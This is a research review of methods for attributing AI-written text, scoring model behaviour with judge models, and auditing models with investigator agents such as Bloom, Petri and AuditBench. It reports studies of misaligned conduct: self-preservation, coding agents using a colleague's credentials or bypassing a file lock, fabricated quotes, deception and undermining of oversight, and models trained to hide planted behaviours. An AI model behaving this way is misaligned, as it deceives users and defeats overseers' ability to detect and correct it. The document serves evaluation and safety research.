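Texts contain plenty of evidence about which model wrote them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompts to five chat models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each to recognize which model wrote a response. It identified the correct model for 97.1 percent of new responses, compared with 20 percent by chance. Four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were harder to tell apart, with an accuracy of 59.8 percent compared with 25 percent by chance.

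Much of the signal is in word choice. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each response, and it was about 50 percent with only the first word or word fragment. But accuracy also stayed above 90 percent after another model rephrased or translated the responses, so models must also differ in what they write about.

Classifiers do less well on unfamiliar material. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested its classifier on new kinds of text from new model versions. The classifier scored 74 percent, 9 points more than the best alternative. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites evidence of distinguishing signals even between models that differ only in their random starting values or the order of their training data. It also cites evidence that identification does not always transfer from one language to another.

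A language model asked "who wrote this?" has no labeled examples, so it has to rely on whatever it learned in training about how each model writes. A classifier can use the signal in the text to identify the author, so if the language model fails, it probably can't use that signal.

### The history of self-recognition claims

Interest in self-recognition comes partly from the worry that a model acting as a judge will favor text it recognizes as its own. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) reviews the dispute over whether models have this ability. Panickssery et al. (2024) reported that GPT-4 recognized its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time without training for the task. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov et al., 2024) tested ten models on answers to questions that models had written as identity checks, and found no consistent self-recognition. The models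 tended to pick the answer they considered best, and they largely agreed on which models gave the best answers, so only a strong model would appear to recognize itself on such a test.

Results also depend on how recognition is scored. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed the model each pair of texts in both orders, so that favoring the first one would not help. For single texts, they checked whether the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after someone else's. A model can pass that test while answering "no" to both. Barkhordar and Thapa point out that the Llama model largely lost its ability to tell its own text from other models' when the texts were similar in length.

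Length was also the main cue in Barkhordar and Thapa's experiments, which used solutions to Python programming problems. GPT-5 correctly identified its own solution 82 percent of the time when it was paired with one by Grok 4 Fast. But GPT-5 writes much longer code than Grok, and always choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 writes short code and scored only 29 to 31 percent, well below chance, because it kept picking the other model's longer solution. Across 14 combinations of models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one.

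For single solutions, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model claims its own solutions and how often it disclaims others' solutions. One third of the solutions were the model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would have a raw accuracy of 67 percent but a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. The five models' balanced accuracy ranged from 49 to 58 percent.

Barkhordar and Thapa also showed judge models two solutions, named the two models that had written them, and asked which solution one of those two had written. On two pairs of models, every judge did worse than chance. Some judges could tell the two styles apart but attached the wrong name to each. An early version of the prompt listed the names in the same order as the solutions, and most judges scored 86 to 99 percent from that order alone.

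Two other studies are more favorable to self-recognition. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that models hold the relevant information internally but fail to express it when they see only one text. The researchers recorded a model's internal state after each text and used labeled examples to find patterns typical of its own writing and of others'. They then checked which pattern a new text fitted better and altered the internal state to match, which raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 39 to 83 percent. This is good evidence that the information is there, but because the method relies on labeled examples, it resembles a trained classifier. The researchers also plotted Qwen's internal states with and without asking it whether it had written the text. When it was asked, its own writing stood out more clearly from other text, while the boundary between human text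 and ChatGPT's blurred. The researchers take this as a sign that the model is aware of its own writing.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own one-sentence summaries, and close to zero to having written summaries by people. However, it was about as confident that it had written summaries by a base model, which lacks the later training that produces an assistant. It seems to have been judging whether it could have written the text, which is enough to reject human writing but not to distinguish between assistants that write alike.

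### Ten models with a list of candidates

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava et al., 2025) tested self-recognition and identification on the same texts. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The prompts asked for essays and explanations on everyday topics, such as the benefits of remote work. Every model then judged all 2,000 texts.

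In the yes-or-no task, a model that always denied authorship would have been right 90 percent of the time. The models' accuracy averaged 82 percent on the short texts and 72 percent on the long ones. Some models almost never claimed to have written a text, while GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, claimed nearly half of them.

When the models had to pick the author of a text from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. Between 94 and 97.7 percent of their guesses went to GPT and Claude models, which had written 40 percent of the texts. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves as the author. Telling the models beforehand that one of the ten had written the text made little difference.

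This preference for GPT and Claude can't fully explain the low accuracy. A model that gave 97.7 percent of its guesses to them could still have been right about 42 percent of the time if it had matched every GPT and Claude text to the model that wrote it. So the models must also have failed to tell those texts apart. Three of the four GPT and Claude candidates came from OpenAI, and confusing GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini counted as an error.

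When asked directly, nine of the ten models named their own family every time, while GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in half its answers. Bai and colleagues therefore examined the written reasoning of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM. These models often placed GPT, Claude and Gemini in a top tier and treated good writing as evidence that one of those three was the author. GLM, itself a Chinese model, discounted one candidate as a Chinese model that might have "certain stylistic patterns or limitations". GPT-5 at one point ruled itself out on the mistaken grounds that GPT-5 had not been released. It also attributed a text to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely", but the text was by Gemini, which used that phrase more often than any other model.

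The reasoning suggests that the models were partly matching the quality of a text to the fame of a developer. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why they rarely guessed Gemini, which they also praised. Gemini and the other five developers' models together received at most 6 percent of the guesses. The models may also favor GPT and Claude because of how often those names appear in training data.

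### Five newer models with no list

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues reported much better results in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, published on December 1, 2026. They collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. They then asked five models, possibly including some of the 34, to name the developer, family and exact version of the model that wrote each text, without tools or a list of candidates. The prompt also asked the five models to list the features they noticed, with quotes, and to weigh the evidence.

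| Detector | Right lab, all texts (%) | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (%) | Right lab, texts from other eight labs (%) | Right family (%) | Right exact model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 41.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8 | 97.5 | 12.0 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6 | 58.8 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
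| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1 | 28.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right lab for 98 percent of texts from the three largest labs, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for nearly all of them. No detector exceeded 35 percent on texts from the other eight labs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored slightly below 12 percent overall, which is the accuracy it would have had by always answering "OpenAI".

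The detectors caught 98 percent of the texts by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but they were often wrong when they named either lab. Opus 5.5 was right only 41 percent of the time when it named Anthropic and 33 percent when it named OpenAI. Even Fable 5.2 was right only 51 and 39 percent of the time. The detectors attributed to these two labs a large share of the texts that smaller labs' models had written. Their answers would be more reliable in a collection with more GPT and Claude text, so anyone using such a detector needs to know roughly which models are likely to be in their collection.

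Recognizing the lab was also much easier than recognizing the exact model. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon were both released after Opus 5.5, but it still recognized the lab for at least 94 percent of their texts. This suggests that a lab's style carries over from one version to the next.

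The models showed little sign of being especially good at recognizing texts from their own family. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon were all slightly less accurate on their own lab's texts than on those of the other two large labs. DeepSeek never attributed a DeepSeek model's text to DeepSeek. Sol did best on OpenAI's texts, but it named OpenAI as the source of most texts, whichever lab they came from.

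In their explanations, the three best detectors describe each lab's style fairly consistently. According to them, GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence and often uses aphorisms. Claude is charitable to opposing views, uses dry humor and ends quietly. Gemini piles up adjectives and clichés, and invents named sources and quotes in its news articles. The detectors also rely on punctuation, associating GPT with leaving out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude with spaces around dashes, and Gemini with mixing curly and straight quotation marks. Sol and DeepSeek give less useful descriptions, and attribute supposed GPT traits to other labs' texts more often than to GPT's.

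### Kimi K3 and other mistaken identities

The three best detectors attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for the earlier models Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, on 93 and 77 percent of their texts, but it did not do so for any Kimi K3 text.

A possible reason is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Desai and colleagues cite an advisory by US agencies reporting that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Ko and colleagues found that distillation leaves recognizable traces. Their method identified the known source of every distilled model they tested.

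The other possibility is that detectors name a well-known model when they don't recognize a style. To distinguish between the two explanations, Desai and colleagues measured the stylistic distance between models, using the frequency of 150 common words and 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length. Detectors attributed more of a model's texts to Claude when its style was closer to Claude's relative to GPT's, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were both closer in style to Claude than to GPT or Gemini. All three detectors also identified Claude's dry wit in these two models' texts.

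So the mistakes about Kimi K3 seem to reflect a real resemblance to Claude. For most other open-weight texts that the detectors attributed to Claude, they cited few of Claude's distinguishing traits, so those attributions look more like default guesses. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the detector observed the text well or guessed badly.

### What changed between the two studies

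The gap between 10 percent and 98 percent is partly due to scoring. Bai and colleagues counted only the exact model as correct, whereas the 98 percent figure is for identifying the lab. The newer detectors identified the exact model between 0 and 10.7 percent of the time, though the texts came from 34 authors and the detectors had no list of them. The 98 percent figure also covers texts from only three labs. Across all 11 labs, the best detector was 60 percent accurate.

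Even so, detectors seem to have improved. Those in the later study are about a year newer, and the best of them are less prone to naming GPT and Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI models wrote 24 percent of the texts in that study. Fable 5.2 named those two labs for about 54 percent of the texts and Opus 5.5 for about 62 percent, which is still far too often but well below the 94 to 97.7 percent in Bai and colleagues' study. Sol and DeepSeek named them for 93 and 99 percent, much like the 2025 models. These two had the same prompt and texts as the others, so a better prompt and a different set of source models are clearly not enough to remove the bias.

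The later study's prompt may still have helped. It required a close reading, while Bai and colleagues asked for a single name and capped each reply at 50 tokens (words or word fragments). The later study also tested whether models could tell AI prose from human prose. On that task, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with general capability across 61 models given the same prompt, and replacing a bare question with the detailed prompt raised Sol's accuracy only from 88 to 90 percent. This suggests that the newer models were the main cause of the better results, but the evidence is indirect, because naming a lab may depend more on the prompt than spotting AI prose does.

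The later texts were also longer, typically 900 to 2,000 words. Length is unlikely to explain much, because Opus 5.5 named the right lab for all 29 texts under 500 words from the three large labs. To measure how much each change contributed, researchers would need to run the newer models on Bai and colleagues' texts, once with each prompt.

### Why a name is not a behavior profile

A detector can identify Claude by its spaced dashes and quiet endings, but these features don't indicate how often Claude abandons a correct answer when a user objects. In both studies, the models wrote essays, stories and articles. No one pressured them to lie or offered them a forbidden tool, so a detector could identify the author of every text without seeing any evidence of how the models behave in those situations.

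Recognizing which model wrote a text would help a detector predict that model's behavior if the detector also knew how the model tends to behave. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, however, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from a model's name alone were hardly specific to that model. The best detectors also usually identify only the lab that made the model, whereas rates of behavior are measured for individual models.

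Knowing which model wrote a text can even make an assessment worse, because the judge may rely on the model's reputation instead of evidence. The models in Bai and colleagues' study had opinions about which developers were best, and a judge with such opinions may give a different score when told who wrote the text. Guessing the author could have a similar effect. A judge that mistook Kimi K3 for Claude might expect it to behave like Claude, but a similar prose style doesn't show that the two models give in to pressure equally often.

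Some traits in the detectors' explanations are closer to dispositions. Inventing quotes in a news article, for example, is a form of dishonesty, and a tester could measure how often each model does it. Desai and colleagues' profiles record how often detectors mention this habit, not how often Gemini invents quotes. GPT-5's mistake about "not merely" shows that a model can confidently associate a habit with the wrong author. To check a claim that Gemini fabricates sources, a tester would therefore need to count the fabricated sources in articles by Gemini and by other models.

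## Scoring a model's traits from transcripts

A tester can count some habits, such as putting spaces around dashes. Others, such as flattery or excessive caution, require judgment, so in transcript scoring a judge reads what the target model did and scores it. Unlike a forecaster, the judge doesn't have to predict the target's behavior. The judge can still misread it, and the usual check is whether people reading the same transcript would give it the same score.

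### From a rubric to a behavior profile

The procedure starts with a rubric that defines a trait and how to score it. The judge applies the rubric to many of the target's transcripts, and the tester turns the scores into an average or a rate. Repeating this for several traits produces a behavior profile. People also score a sample of the transcripts to check the judge.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool from Anthropic that automates everything except the human check. It has four stages:

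1. **Understanding:** a model reads a researcher's description of a behavior, along with any example transcripts, and works out what to measure.
2. **Ideation:** a model writes scenarios that might provoke the behavior.
3. **Rollout:** a model acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the target calls.
4. **Judgment:** a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

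The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher. Anthropic published results for 16 models with the tool. For self-preservation, the share was 87 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 7 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so two models from the same lab can have very different profiles.

The result also depends on which model runs the conversations, because a judge can't score behavior that the conversation never brought out. In one test, Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become increasingly peppy. The instructed model scored about 6 points higher than the normal model when most models ran the conversations, but only 1 point higher when GPT-5 did.

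Averaging across situations can hide differences between models. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a model steer the rest toward one of three situations. In one, the user only asked questions. In another, the coding model being tested failed to log in while a colleague's login details were in a nearby file. In the third, the file it needed to edit was locked. A judge with a broad rubric scored how far each of three coding models went beyond what the user asked for, from 1 to 10.

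The averages were close, at 1.53 for Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra. But when yes-or-no judges scored each situation with its own narrow rubric, each model was the worst of the three in one situation. DeepSeek used the colleague's login most often, GPT-5.6 Terra got around the file lock most often, and Kimi K3 treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. The broad scores also varied more by situation than by model. Average scores are therefore comparable only if the models faced the same situations, and a separate rate for each situation is more informative.

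### Agreement on one response and on a model's average

Researchers can compare a judge's scores with people's for each response, or they can compare the average scores for each model. The first comparison shows whether the judge and people agree on how individual responses differ, and the second shows whether they rank the models in the same order. If the models hardly differ, most of the variation between responses comes from the prompts, so a judge could agree with people on individual responses and still rank the models badly.

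In practice, agreement is usually higher for averages because random errors cancel out. Suppose that models typically differ from the overall mean by half a point on a five-point scale, and that a single rating typically misses a model's true level by one point in a random direction. The expected correlation between one judge's rating and one person's rating is the variance between models divided by the total variance:

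0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.20

If the judge and the person each rate 12 responses per model and average them, the variance of the error is 12 times smaller:

0.5² / (0.5² + 1²/12) = 0.75

Neither has become better at scoring a response. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If a judge always scores one model half a point too high because of its style, scoring more responses won't remove that error.

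*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement. The 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts five times each, giving 2,500 responses. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the responses, but none rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, with about three ratings for each.

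The five traits came from an analysis of how the models described themselves. Responsiveness means adapting to the user and engaging with them. Deference means keeping to the request and withholding judgment. Guardedness means being cautious and ready to refuse, boldness means being original and confident, and verbosity means adding things nobody asked for, such as disclaimers and offers of further help.

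| Trait | People with each other, single responses | Judges with people, single responses | Judges with people, model averages from the same 300 responses | Judges with people, using the judges' averages from all 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
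| Deference | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The table gives intraclass correlations for single responses and Pearson correlations at the model level. An intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between responses rather than between raters. On single responses, the Pearson correlation between judges and people ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

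People often disagreed with each other, which limits how well any judge could match them. The square root of their agreement, as with the noise ceiling, gives a maximum correlation of about 0.66 for guardedness and 0.45 for deference. The judges were close to the limit on guardedness but far below it on deference, so disagreement among people can't fully explain the poor result on deference. The average correlation between pairs of judges was also lower for deference (0.32) than for guardedness (0.83).

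Agreement on model averages was higher for every trait, but the figures from the same 300 responses are somewhat inflated. Contreras chose those responses to cover the full range of judge scores, and wider variation tends to raise a correlation. The judges and the people also read the same responses, about a dozen from each model, so an unusual response could shift both averages in the same direction.

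The judges' averages from all 2,500 responses better show whether a judge's profile of a model matches people's impression of it. The correlations between these averages and the human averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.63. Noise in the human averages limits the expected correlation to about 0.56 for deference and verbosity and 0.79 for guardedness. With only 25 models, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for guardedness runs from 0.18 to 0.84, and the interval for deference includes zero.

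Contreras calls the order of the traits a "concreteness gradient" because agreement was highest on traits that are easier to observe. This makes sense, since a refusal or a warning is visible in the text, while judging deference depends on what the reader thinks the user wanted. But Contreras presents the gradient as a description, not a tested explanation. It also fits the model averages less well, where verbosity, probably the easiest trait to count, ranks fourth of five.

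A judge can also score a concrete trait using the wrong evidence. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, although a long answer isn't verbose if the user needed all of it. People's ratings correlated at only 0.44. Noise in the human averages explains some of that gap. Dividing 0.44 by the ceiling of 0.56 to correct for it gives about 0.79, so people may rely on length almost as much as the judges do.

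### Errors that averaging does not remove

Contreras also compared people's ratings with the models' descriptions of themselves. The average correlation was only 0.09, and verbosity was the only trait with a sizable correlation, at 0.40. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded.

For responsiveness, unusually, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't weaken the link with the judges. Contreras suggests that training may have given the judges and the targets the same idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. The evidence is tentative because the difference between the two correlations is barely statistically significant (p = 0.042) and would not be significant after correcting for testing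 five traits. If this explanation is right, adding more transcripts or similarly trained judges would not fix the error, and agreement among the judges would not reveal it.

In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) tested how much extra observers help when the right answer is known. They gave 100 GPT-4o agents a level from 1 to 6 on each Big Five trait, using adjectives such as "timid" and "silent" for low extraversion. Each agent then talked with 15 other GPT-4o agents playing its friends, relatives or colleagues, going through five scenarios with each one. Afterward, each of these observers filled in a 50-item personality questionnaire about the agent, and the researchers averaged the answers.

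The averaged ratings correlated with the assigned levels at 0.84 to 0.86 for four traits, but at only 0.55 for openness. Huang and Hadfi point out that openness is hard to observe in people too, because much of it concerns imagination and curiosity. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five to seven observers. Each observer saw different conversations, so adding one provided new evidence as well as another opinion. The leveling-off suggests that the observers shared most of the remaining errors, or that the agents didn't fully act out their assigned personalities.

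The agents' ratings of themselves were closer to the assigned levels, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. But the adjectives were still in their instructions when they rated themselves, so they could repeat the description without having acted on it. Huang and Hadfi therefore had people rate some of the agents from their conversations. The observers' ratings matched the human ratings better than the self-ratings did on agreeableness (0.85 compared with 0.63), neuroticism (0.42 and 0.22) and openness (0.48 and −0.25), but slightly less well on extraversion (0.76 and 0.79). The human sample was small, so these figures are rough.

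On a five-point scale, observers also rated the agents' agreeableness an average of 0.91 points higher than the agents rated their own. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training to please users distorts how models describe themselves. Alternatively, agents instructed to be disagreeable may still have behaved politely, so that observers rated their behavior correctly while the agents' self-ratings accurately reflected their instructions. Either way, the study's roles were designed to differ sharply, and the natural differences between two assistants are likely to be smaller and harder to detect.

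### What Bloom's validation shows

Gupta and colleagues also used planted behaviors to test Bloom. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery or excessive emotional bonding with the user. They hid these instructions from the model running the conversations and from the judge, then compared the results with the same model's results without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the normal one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the normal model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

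This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong tendency, but weaker evidence that its rates are accurate, because a judge that scored every transcript too high could still separate the two models.

To compare model judges with people, the researchers hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviors, and eleven models then scored the same transcripts. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's announcement gives lower figures for some other judges, including 0.47 for GPT-5, 0.27 for o4-mini and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B.

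Forty transcripts are enough to show that Opus 4.1 did much better than GPT-5 with this prompt. The usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and 0.17 to 0.69 for GPT-5. But the researchers had refined the prompt by correcting mistakes that Claude judges made, so GPT-5 might do better with a prompt developed for it.

The sample is too small to show how well a judge scores any particular behavior, because it has only three or four transcripts for each. A judge could be excellent on 11 behaviors and useless on the twelfth and still have a high overall correlation. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on transcripts with very low or very high scores, so a sample with more borderline cases would probably have given a lower correlation. Whether a correlation of 0.86 is as good as a human rater's depends on how closely two people would agree on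 the same 40 transcripts.

Gupta and colleagues also had judges score the same transcripts five times. Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. Consistent scores make results easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong. The validation predates Claude Opus 4.5, so anyone using a newer judge would need to repeat the comparison with people. Anthropic has since integrated Bloom with Petri, its tool for investigator agents, which choose their own tests.

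### Clear cases and disputed ones

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) later validated a different set of judges on a larger sample and measured how well people agreed with each other. The study cut off records of agents' work at a risky moment and had 20 models write the next thought and action. In one scenario, a user asks a smart-home agent to turn off devices, some of which are unsafe to disable. Judges labeled how clearly the model recognized the risk, what type of action it took (such as carrying out the request, asking for confirmation or refusing) and whether the action was safe.

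Three people independently labeled each of 243 samples, and five judges labeled them too. The researchers compared the judges' most common label with a final human label.

| Label | People with each other (%) | Judges with people (%) | Judges with people when all five judges agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk detection | 63.8 | 68.2 | 94.7 |
| Action type | 78.4 | 81.6 | 100 |
| Action safety | 88.9 | 78.6 | 97.4 |
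| Overall | 77.1 | 76.5 | 97.7 |

Overall, the judges seem to agree with people about as much as people agree with each other. But on action safety, the most important label for the study's conclusions, they were 10 points below the human figure. The safety judges also had an advantage over an ordinary judge, because their instructions explained the risk in each scenario.

The overall comparison slightly favors the judges. It compares the combined label from five judges with a settled human label, while the human figure compares individuals. It also leaves out 17 samples on which the judges had no single most common label. Counting those as errors would lower their agreement from 76.5 to about 71 percent. However, Shang and colleagues deliberately included cases that divided the judges, so the sample may be harder than the benchmark as a whole.

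The 97.7 percent figure applies to the 86 samples (35 percent of the total) on which all five judges agreed. When the judges were split on whether an action was safe, the majority matched the human label in only 29 of 46 cases (63 percent), which is not clearly better than chance with two possible labels. Agreement among judges therefore helps identify which labels to trust, but a tester who accepted only unanimous labels would still have needed people to review about two thirds of the samples.

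These errors matter more when the difference under study is small. Leading models acted unsafely in 27 to 40 percent of cases where they had no safe way to do what the user asked, and in 5 to 7 percent where they had one. Judge errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap, but they could explain a difference of a few percentage points between two models.

### High agreement on a rare behavior

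*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) shows how far chance can inflate percentage agreement on a rare behavior. In the study, agents solved math problems with a calculator that returned a wrong result 15 percent of the time. One of the labels recorded whether the agent had checked the calculator's work. A fixed rule assigned this label by looking for a repeated calculation, but a judge's labels would have the same statistical problem.

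The rule agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 transcripts, or 82.7 percent. The reviewer had found the agent checking its work in only six of them, so a rule that marked every transcript as having no checking would have agreed on 75, or 92.6 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29 for the rule used. The reported errors imply that this rule found checking in 16 transcripts and that the reviewer agreed on only four of them. It often counted an agent stuck in a loop as checking its work, because the agent kept repeating the same calculation.

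The reviewer could see the automatic labels, which might have raised agreement. Adeniji and colleagues therefore gave 40 randomly chosen transcripts to two other people without showing them any labels. These two agreed on 30 of the 40, and their kappa was also 0.29. The rule clearly made mistakes, but people also disagreed about what counted as checking. A more capable judge would not solve that problem, because no judge can closely match both people when they disagree.

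The two people agreed more often on narrower questions. In all 40 transcripts, they agreed on whether the final answer was correct. In a separate set of 35 cases where the calculator had been wrong, they agreed in 32 on which number the agent then used. But they agreed in only 24 of 42 cases on whether the agent had quietly corrected the error, meaning it used the right number without redoing the calculation or mentioning the mistake. A tester could therefore have a judge record which number the agent used, whether it repeated the calculation and whether it mentioned the error, then apply a fixed definition to turn the three answers into a label.

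## Investigating a model and describing it in words

Forecasting and transcript scoring both start with a named trait. A judge given a rubric for flattery, for example, isn't asked to report that the model gets defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. To find traits that nobody listed, a tester can have an investigator agent question the target over many turns, or have a model read two targets' responses to the same prompts and describe how they differ. Both methods produce claims in words, which need to be tested separately.

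### How an investigator agent works

An investigator agent forms a guess about the target, designs a conversation that should bring out the behavior if the guess is right, reads the replies and revises the guess. After several rounds, it reports what it found. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the investigator tests for sycophancy by playing a user at the start of a manic episode. The user has been awake for two days and wants help emptying a savings account and driving to Nevada that night. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, it may be cautious in general, or it may have reacted only to an obvious warning sign.

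To find out, the investigator can return the conversation to an earlier point and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip, without mentioning the savings. The abandoned conversation stays in the investigator's context but not the target's, so the investigator can compare two responses from the same starting point. If the target plans the trip without raising concerns, its caution probably depends on how openly the user describes the danger. But the softer request is also less clearly harmful, so someone still has to decide whether going along with it counts as sycophancy.

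The example comes from Petri, an open-source tool for such audits that Anthropic launched in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a scenario. The investigator, which Petri's documentation calls the auditor, plays the user and makes up tool results, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10, much as in Bloom. The judge scores a list of traits and also rates the audit itself, because a low score for misconduct means little if the scenario was implausible or the investigator got stuck in a loop. At launch, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions and found cases of deception, undermining of oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to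 Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI lab. The latest version has an add-on that makes tests more realistic, because some targets suspect they are being tested.

### Planted behaviors as a known answer

The instructions and the judge's list still steer a Petri audit toward traits that someone had in mind. An investigator without such guidance is harder to test, because nobody has a complete list of a model's tendencies to check its report against. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by planting the behaviors. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one version favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only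 positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behavior by fine-tuning the model on either conversations in which the assistant behaved that way or 40,000 invented documents reporting that it did. The resulting models often revealed the behavior when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. A weaker method used only examples of answers that revealed nothing, while a stronger one also penalized answers that revealed the behavior. Combining 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of training concealment gave 56 target models. All 56 showed the planted behavior more than the original Llama did.

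The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always write system prompts and hold conversations with the target, and in most setups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten correct. Each setup had 16 runs per target.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate (%) |
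|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, user simulation or prefilling, used directly | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0 |
| User simulation with generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Results of Petri audits | 30.9 |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3 |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user simulation, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, it continues a reply whose first words the investigator chose. All three can reveal things the target has learned not to mention as an assistant, but they helped only when an auxiliary model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

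Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity helped less. On targets trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, five such tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. With the stronger concealment method, they made the investigator slightly less successful. Steering toward honesty, which adds a pattern of internal activity associated with honest answers, hurt the investigator's performance overall.

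The target's training affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the success rate fell from 51.3 percent on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and had weaker concealment, to 22.2 percent on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and had stronger concealment. No tool improved the success rate on the hardest targets by more than 2.1 points. Text completion with generated prompts reached 86.6 and 82.6 percent on the two groups trained on documents but averaged 58.0 percent overall, which implies about 31 percent on the targets trained on conversations.

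These figures look better than they would in a real audit, because the investigator was allowed ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. It would also produce ten guesses about a model with nothing planted in it, and a developer reading the list couldn't tell which to believe. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a current frontier model would probably do better.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to natural dispositions. Fine-tuning on one narrow behavior changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, so Sheshadri and colleagues expect planted behaviors to be easier to find than tendencies that emerge more diffusely. But these targets had also learned to hide their behavior, whereas a model that flatters users normally does so openly. Llama also has quirks that weren't planted, and an investigator that accurately reported one of those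 instead of the planted behavior would fail the test.

### From evidence to the right conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether a tool's output contained useful clues about the hidden behavior. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the investigator, which the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap".

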